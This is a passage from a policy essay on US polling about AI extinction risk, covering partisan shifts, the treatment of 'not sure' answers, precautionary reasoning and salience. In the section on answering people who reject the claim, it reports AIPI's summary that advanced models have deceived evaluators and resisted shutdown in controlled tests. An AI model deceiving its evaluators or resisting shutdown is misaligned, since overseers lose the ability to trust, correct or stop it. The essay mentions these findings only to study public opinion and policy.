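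Trump's posts can't have caused the changes that Pew found, because its survey ended on 28 June, before the posts (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Earlier signals might have contributed. In November 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public hostility on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Democrats may also have reacted to who was in power. By February 2026, they had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). A similar gap opened in views of AI companies between 2024 and 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

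These signals might help explain why liberals' concern about AI ending humanity has risen 19 points since 2023. They are a poor explanation of conservative opinion on that claim, which barely changed.

Some researchers expect the parties to move further apart. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers used latent class analysis to sort people into four groups by their beliefs about AI's economic effects. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred policies that would help workers adapt. These beliefs matched existing political preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

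The warning is plausible, but the survey was about prices and jobs rather than extinction, and it measured opinion at only one point in time. Such divisions may not be fixed, since Pew found that Republicans were the more worried party in 2023 and Democrats were in 2026.

### After the "hoax" posts

Polls from the weeks after the posts show wider party gaps than most earlier ones. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. In an earlier poll, reported in YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so. Democrats look unchanged and Republicans much less worried, as one would expect if Republicans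 had followed Trump.

The comparison doesn't prove that they did. The two polls were by different pollsters and used different samples, and other news broke in between. Even in October, most Republicans and most Democrats wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. And saying that AI isn't moving too fast is not the same as rejecting a claim about extinction.

The gap between the parties on extinction was 4 points in YouGov's spring poll and 16 points in Ipsos's October poll, but the polls asked different questions, one about concern and the other about a high risk. The Politico poll found a larger divide over policy than over the danger. According to Blaze Media, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause in AI development, although equal shares thought destruction almost certain. Trump posted while the poll was under way. Public First interviewed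 people from 13 to 15 September, so it could compare Trump voters who answered before the posts with those who answered after. People who respond on the first day may differ from those who respond on the third, but both groups would have answered the same question.

Following the same people over time would be better still, and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has a panel that could do this. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, of whom 1,241 had also answered in February and March. Both rounds came before the posts, so a third could show whether Republicans who were unsure about a claim in the summer now reject it. Analysts would first need to separate "don't know", "not sure" and refusals, which the published tables combine in one column.

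An experiment could isolate the effect of the political signal. Researchers could ask people how likely extinction from AI is and how sure they are, then randomly assign them to read Trump's post, Amodei's warning or neither. Both statements are real, so the experiment would require no deception. The important comparison would be between Republicans and Democrats who began unsure. Researchers could see whether the two groups moved in opposite directions and whether they gave the same answers a month later. If unsure Republicans who read Trump's post became certain that extinction won't happen and stayed certain, a political signal would have turned their uncertainty into firm rejection.

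## How policymakers should treat hedged answers and outright rejection

An official who reads a poll on AI has to decide whether and how to count hedged answers. Leaving them out can change what the public appears to want.

How policymakers treat "not sure" answers hardly matters for one policy question in YouGov's spring 2026 survey, but it matters a great deal for another. When asked whether AI should be more regulated, 48% said much more and 27% somewhat more, while 13% wanted no change or less regulation and 11% were not sure. When asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were not sure. The table shows both results under different treatments of the unsure.

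| Treatment of the unsure | Want more regulation | Support the block | Oppose the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report them separately | 75% | 31% | 40% |
| Leave them out | 85% | 44% | 56% |
| Split them evenly | About 80% | 46% | 55% |
| Add them all to the supporters | 86% | 61% | 40% |
| Add them all to the opponents | 75% | 31% | 70% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

At least three-quarters of Americans want more regulation however hedged answers are counted, so an official can report that result without deciding what those answers mean. The result was similar in a March telephone poll, in which 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI and 13% said it was (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

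The result on the block depends on how an official treats the people who were unsure. Opponents lead by nine points, somewhat more than chance alone would usually produce, but they are a minority of everyone interviewed. They become a majority if the official leaves out the unsure, or if about a third of the unsure would join them when pressed. Supporters would need about two-thirds of the unsure to overtake them. YouGov didn't ask which way the unsure leaned, so a majority against the block and a lead for its supporters are both possible.

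The answers to the two questions are compatible. At least about 6% of the sample must have wanted both more regulation and a block on state laws, which makes sense for anyone who prefers one national rule. Many people seem to have decided that AI needs rules but not who should write them. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a similar result from a Fox News poll, in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate.

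### What people want and how large the risk is

People know their own preferences, so a poll is good evidence of what they want, but it is poor evidence of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* discusses that poll and warns against treating majority opinion on this as "a good proxy for reality". The same caution applies to a majority that rejects the claim.

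Americans want policy debates about AI to consider both science and the public's values. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they thought that 57% of the focus should be on science and 42% on values. Some of the survey's other questions were about values alone, so experts on AI can't correct people's answers to them. For example, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its potential benefits.

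Most policy questions mix people's estimates of a risk with how much risk they will accept. One person may want a pause in AI development because they put the chance of extinction at 40%, and would drop the idea if they thought it was 1%. Another may want a pause at any chance above zero. A pollster could tell them apart by asking, "Suppose most experts agreed that the chance was 1 in 1,000. Would you support a pause? What if it was 1 in 100, or 1 in 10?" The answers would show how much risk people accept, and an official could combine them with the best available estimate of the risk.

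### Counting only definite opinions

The argument for leaving out unsure respondents is that a legislature has to vote yes or no, people without a view lose nothing when others choose, and anyone with a view is free to state it. By this reasoning, the balance among definite opinions is the fairest guide to what the public wants.

A strict version of this rule would also exclude "somewhat" answers, which are hedged too. For the block, that would leave the 13% who strongly support it and the 23% who strongly oppose it, and exclude almost two-thirds of the sample. Few officials would want to go that far, but it isn't obvious why someone who "somewhat" supports a policy they first heard of a minute ago should count when someone who admits to having no view doesn't.

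People who give no opinion in a poll can still have preferences, which the results then leave out. Adam Berinsky calls this "exclusion bias" in his book *Silent Voices* (2004). In an earlier article, *Silent Voices* (2002), he found that poorer people and believers in political equality, who tend to support the welfare state, had more trouble forming consistent opinions on welfare policy and so were less likely to state any. Polls therefore gave too much weight to opponents of a larger role for government.

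On school integration, people who gave no opinion leaned the other way. *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) analysed a 1992 question on whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children go to the same schools. More than a third of people gave no opinion. Berinsky modelled whether people answered together with which side they took, and found that whatever made people willing to answer also made them more likely to favour integration. The poll had overstated support because some opponents kept quiet. The same method predicted the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election better than the raw polls did.

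An official therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as adding a few points to the political left. People's reasons for not giving an opinion also vary. *The willingness to state an opinion* finds that people with lower incomes say "don't know" more often, and argues that income affects whether people feel entitled to have political opinions.

Some groups seem more likely than others to give no opinion on AI. When asked about the block, 37% of women and 23% of men were not sure, as were 34% of people without a degree and 23% of graduates. In the Politico poll, 22% had no answer on whether to pause AI development. Blaze Media reports that figure as 16% among Trump voters and 13% among Harris voters, so it must have been well above 22% among everyone else, most of whom are non-voters.

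Leaving out people who are unsure may not change the overall balance much. Among people with an opinion on the block, 40% of women and 47% of men supported it, so doing so underweights women, who were more opposed. It also underweights non-graduates, who were more supportive, since 48% of those with an opinion supported the block, compared with 35% of graduates. If the unsure people in each group would split like the rest of their group, including them changes total support by less than one point, whether an official adjusts for sex or education. But that assumption failed on school integration, where people who didn't answer differed from otherwise similar people who did.

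Defenders of the rule can reply that elections also leave out people who stay at home. But nonvoters know they are giving up their say, and people who tick "not sure" in a survey haven't agreed to that. One of the main reasons to use polls is also that they reach people who don't vote.

Pressing everyone for an answer doesn't solve the problem either. Elkjær and Wlezien point out that this leads to more guessing on obscure issues, which can create or hide a difference in opinion between rich and poor. An official might then respond to a class divide that the survey created.

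### Treating the unsure as not having consented

Some people think officials should count those who are unsure about accepting AI risk with those who refuse it. They argue that if companies expose everyone to a risk of death, everyone should have a say in it, and someone who is unsure hasn't agreed, just as a patient who tells a surgeon "I'm not sure" hasn't agreed to an operation.

The complaint behind the consent rule is common. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders telling a forum in Washington that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". In the Politico poll, only 31% wanted development to continue, so under the rule the other 69% hadn't agreed to it.

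But only 48% wanted a pause, so 52% hadn't agreed to one. The rule works against whichever option an official tests, and somebody has to choose which option needs consent. The block on state laws has the same problem, since only 31% consent to it and only 40% want to leave the states free to pass their own.

A defender might answer that only the option that could do irreversible harm needs consent. That is reasonable if everyone agrees which option that is. The teacher doesn't agree, because he is certain that AI can't cause extinction, and he might add that a pause could kill patients waiting for drugs that AI would help discover. The rule therefore can't settle the dispute about extinction, because people would have to settle that dispute before they could apply the rule.

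Officials shouldn't treat the lack of objection from most people as public acceptance of AI's risks, and campaigners shouldn't treat a poll in which 48% chose a pause as a public demand for one.

### Uncertainty as a reason for safeguards

The argument from precaution doesn't require people to agree on how likely extinction is. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Extinction would be an enormous harm that nobody could undo.
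2. Nobody can currently show that the chance of AI causing it is negligible.
3. Some safeguards would reduce that chance at a cost far smaller than the harm.
4. Governments should adopt safeguards of that kind even while the chance is in doubt.

*Politico*, a report on the September poll in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that people can support an AI pause while unsure how likely a catastrophe is, because they want safety protocols in place first. A 2023 open letter made the same argument, and its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

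Much depends on the third premise. Let p be the chance of the harm, H its size, r the fraction of the chance that a safeguard removes, and C what the safeguard costs. The safeguard is worth having if p × r × H is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C / (r × H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety standards would remove 10% of the risk and cost 0.1% as much as the harm. They would be worth having if the chance of that harm is above 1%. A long pause that removed 20% of the risk but cost 2% as much as the harm would be worth having only if the chance is above 10%. The actuary, who puts the chance at 2%, could therefore sensibly support standards and oppose a pause. An official who knew only that she thinks extinction unlikely would misjudge her position on one of the two policies.

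Uncertainty can also matter when two people give the same estimate. The pharmacist and the farmer from the earlier example both put the chance of extinction at 10%, but a worrying finding would raise the pharmacist's estimate to 11% and the farmer's to 30%. If a ban on the most advanced AI is justified only when the chance of extinction is above 20%, neither would support one today, and only the farmer might later. That gives him good reason to fund research that could produce the finding and to support rules that keep a ban possible. The pharmacist would expect to gain nothing from either.

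The most serious problem with precaution is that safeguards may also do harm, and how much is uncertain, so a precautionary argument is incomplete if it counts only the dangers of AI. Most Americans in the September CBS News poll thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. If a pause handed the lead to a less careful country, r could even be negative, meaning the safeguard would raise the risk it was supposed to lower.

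That objection is much stronger against some safeguards than others. Requiring an independent test before release delays a product by weeks or months, and a government can repeal the requirement if it proves useless. Precaution supports modest, reversible measures more clearly than drastic ones, but it doesn't automatically justify either.

Not every kind of doubt supports the argument for safeguards. The bus driver's "don't know" isn't evidence about AI, so the fact that 18% of Americans are unsure isn't a reason for safeguards. The doubt in the second premise has to come from evidence, such as the wide range of estimates among people who have studied the question.

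### Doubt about the risk and support for safeguards

Many people seem to reason in a similar way. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported independent safety standards for companies developing AI "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. The survey also found that 25% were not concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Only 14% didn't support the standards, so at least 11% of the sample, or more than two-fifths of the unconcerned, supported them without being concerned.

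Demand Progress (2025), an American advocacy group, found a similar overlap in a poll of 2,000 adults. When asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as developing weapons or blackmailing users, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. But 76% thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. So at least 13% wanted proof of safety without saying that AI could be dangerous. The group's wording may favour its cause, but that should have affected both answers.

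Proposals to slow or pause development had less support than safety standards and drew more unclear answers, though the questions were also worded differently.

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% | About 5% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% | 17% |
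| Reuters and Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI development | 55% | 13% | About 32% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | A pause, as opposed to continued development | 48% | 31% | 22% |

The Reuters figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the question was whether slowing down would be a good or a bad thing. The two pause questions show how much the stated alternative matters. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a question that attributed the proposal to "some experts" and said when the pause would end, but didn't mention anything people would lose. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally"), Public First's question contrasted pausing development to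 reduce risks, because AI is already good enough, with continuing it for significant benefits. Opposition to a pause was almost twice as high in the Public First poll as in Verasight's. The polls were more than a year apart, but it would be surprising if a year of warnings had nearly doubled opposition.

In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. People were also less sure what to do than whether there was a danger: 22% couldn't say what should be done, while 15% couldn't say how great the risk was. An official would be wrong to assume that support for a pause follows from fear of extinction, because some people see the risk without wanting a pause and others want a pause without seeing much risk.

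The best evidence on doubt and regulation comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals that aimed to protect people 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed to promote innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features.

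Before that, people had rated how predictable AI's consequences for society are, from 1 to 7. Those who considered them unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than those who considered them predictable. This fits the idea that uncertainty makes people want protection, but people were rating AI, not their own certainty, and someone can be quite sure that AI is unpredictable. The engineer would probably say so. The bus driver might pick the midpoint, and Lundgren and Tallberg left everyone at the midpoint out of this comparison, so the result shows little about people with no opinion.

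The study also doesn't show that seeing AI as unpredictable causes the preference for safety. It randomized only the proposals, and people who find AI unpredictable may also find it more dangerous, a view that went with a stronger preference for safety too. Every pair of proposals offered two ways to regulate, so the study can't show how many people would have chosen no new rules.

### Informing people first, then asking

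Hedged answers often come from people who know little about a policy, so an official might prefer to learn what they would think if they knew more. Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* discusses the underlying idea that people's interests are what they would want with full information. If governments should serve those interests, and if uninformed answers differ from them, then informed opinion is a better guide than an ordinary poll.

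One way to estimate informed opinion is to simulate it. Althaus uses a survey that includes a politics quiz to work out how people's opinions vary with their quiz scores, income, sex and other characteristics. He then predicts how each person would answer with a top score and everything else unchanged, and adds up the predictions. On most subjects, the totals from such methods differ only modestly from the actual survey results, but on a sizeable minority they differ a lot.

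A crude version of Althaus's method for the block on state laws would use education in place of a quiz. Among graduates, 27% supported the block, 50% opposed it and 23% were not sure. If everyone answered as graduates do, opposition would rise from 40% to 50% of the public. But graduates also differ from other people in their jobs, incomes and politics, and nothing in the survey shows that knowledge explains the gap. Althaus's method can adjust only for the differences that a survey measures.

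Lundgren and Tallberg's results show that it is hard to say whose opinion is informed. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulating it. But highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. An official might therefore draw different conclusions from a simulation based on knowledge than from one based on social position.

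The alternative is to inform people first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, wrote a 20-minute questionnaire on AI policy in which people read background information and then the arguments for and against each proposal before making a decision. A deliberative poll, described earlier, also lets participants discuss the issues and question experts.

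Whoever writes the briefing has a great deal of power over the result. Both sides of a minimum wage debate can agree on what the current law is, but the two sides on extinction disagree about whether the danger belongs in the briefing at all. Giving equal space to Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero would suggest that the truth lies in between. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting each side write its own case and check the other's for errors. They can also brief people on the policy and leave the probability open, since people can weigh the costs of a testing requirement without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

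Policymakers shouldn't expect a briefing to remove all doubt. It may help people who are new to the arguments form a view, but those who already know them would probably remain unsure. An answer of "not sure" is therefore more informative after a briefing than before one. If a fifth of people still can't decide after hearing both cases, officials have learned that the choice is hard and can no longer attribute the result to inattention.

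### Answering people who reject the claim

Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, so an official who treats rejection of that claim as ignorance is taking a side. Officials should instead find out why people reject the claim and respond to their reasons.

Policymakers should first establish what the person rejects. AIPI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI safety, summarises a dispute about early regulation. Opponents argue that AI lets small businesses operate on a scale that only large firms used to manage, and that premature rules would forfeit such gains and give ground to China. This argument objects to a policy and does not deny that AI could cause extinction, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could make it.

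Supporters of regulation reply, in AIPI's account, that advanced models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures people can manage today would be intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure or defence. They add that lost jobs and the demands of data centres strengthen the case. The teacher could dismiss the claims about losing control of AI and still accept the point about jobs, so an official who wants his support for a rule doesn't need to persuade him that AI could cause extinction.

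A critic of this approach would say that some people reject the claims because of plain mistakes or party loyalty, and that replying to them endlessly would let a small group hold up a policy most people want. The critic might also question giving firm rejecters so much attention, since they are probably fewer than the 7% who told Public First there was no risk.

People who reject claims about AI risk shouldn't get a veto over policy. But whether an objection is sound doesn't depend on how many people make it, and one published answer serves everyone who shares the objection. Officials can also correct mistakes more easily once they know what they are. Someone who says that no AI researcher takes extinction seriously needs to hear that some do. Someone who thinks people could always switch off a dangerous AI should be shown evidence from tests of whether that works, and the tests might support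 them. When people reject a claim out of party loyalty, an argument may achieve little, but a public reply still gives undecided people in the same party more than a slogan to go on.

Officials should treat people who are certain that AI will cause extinction the same way, and ask for their reasons. Their certainty is no better as evidence than outright rejection.

### Opinions that few people vote on

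Officials also want to know whether anyone will hold them to account. In the June 2026 poll that Jain describes for the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI, only about 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two didn't say extinction was likely, so a politician who assumed that voters focused on AI mainly feared extinction would misread most of them.

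Asking about AI directly gives a very different impression. In a Fox News poll the month before, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, as reported by Balara (2026) in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. Both results can be right, because people can call many issues urgent but can put only two in their top two, where AI has to compete with the cost of living.

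The ranking is the better guide to how people will vote, but it also has gaps. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2023) reports that over sixty years, about 11% of answers to the American question about the country's most important problem were "don't know" or "no opinion", about three times the share for health care or civil rights. People with lower incomes are less likely to state a priority, so rankings have some of the same exclusion bias as policy questions.

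Salience can also rise suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion access, polls showed that overturning it would be unpopular but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, officials who had relied on the 6% would have no policy ready. Salience is a reasonable guide to current political pressure, but it doesn't measure the size of the risk or give any reason to think that the 27% don't mean what they said.

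### Before acting on a poll

An official can learn most of what matters from a few questions to the pollster:

1. Which claim or policy did people judge, and did the question mention a cost, an alternative or an end date?
2. Could people see "not sure" as an option, and which groups chose it most?
3. Does the result hold if all of the unsure go to one side, and then to the other?
4. How many people gave the strongest answers, and did anyone ask how sure they were?
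5. Did the pollster interview the same people again?
6. Did people come from a random sample or an opt-in panel?
7. How high do they rank the issue among others?

The third question can be answered with simple arithmetic. YouGov's result on more regulation passes, so an official can treat it as a settled preference for more rules, though not for any particular rule. The result on blocking state laws fails. The accurate way to report it is "40% against, 31% in favour, 30% not sure", and an official who wants to claim a mandate on that question should first inform people and ask again. Legislators who must vote before then should defend their vote on its merits and not attribute it to the public.

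The fourth and fifth questions help distinguish people who give similar answers but need different responses. The five people in the earlier example might need the following responses.

| Person | Useful response | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver, no opinion | Explain the choice in plain terms, then ask again | Counting him for either side |
| Nurse, ambivalent | Find out which considerations pull her each way, and look for a policy that respects both | Assuming that she doesn't care |
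| Actuary, 2% | Ask what she would pay to reduce a risk of that size | Reading a low estimate as opposition to safeguards |
| Engineer, 0 to 50% | Support research that could narrow the range, and prefer measures that a government can reverse | Telling her to read more |
| Teacher, firm rejection | Reply to his reasons, and ask which rules he would support on other grounds | Calling him ignorant, or expecting him to oppose every rule |

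Most polls on AI don't yet let officials tell these five apart. Until they do, officials who cite public opinion are safest defending policies that several of the five could accept for different reasons. Independent safety standards appear to be one such policy. The engineer might want them because she can't rule out extinction, the actuary because they cost little compared with a 2% risk, and the teacher because he worries about what AI will do to jobs and wants someone to check the companies' work. Support for a pause depends much more on how likely people think extinction is, so an official who proposes one has to justify that estimate with evidence from outside the polls.
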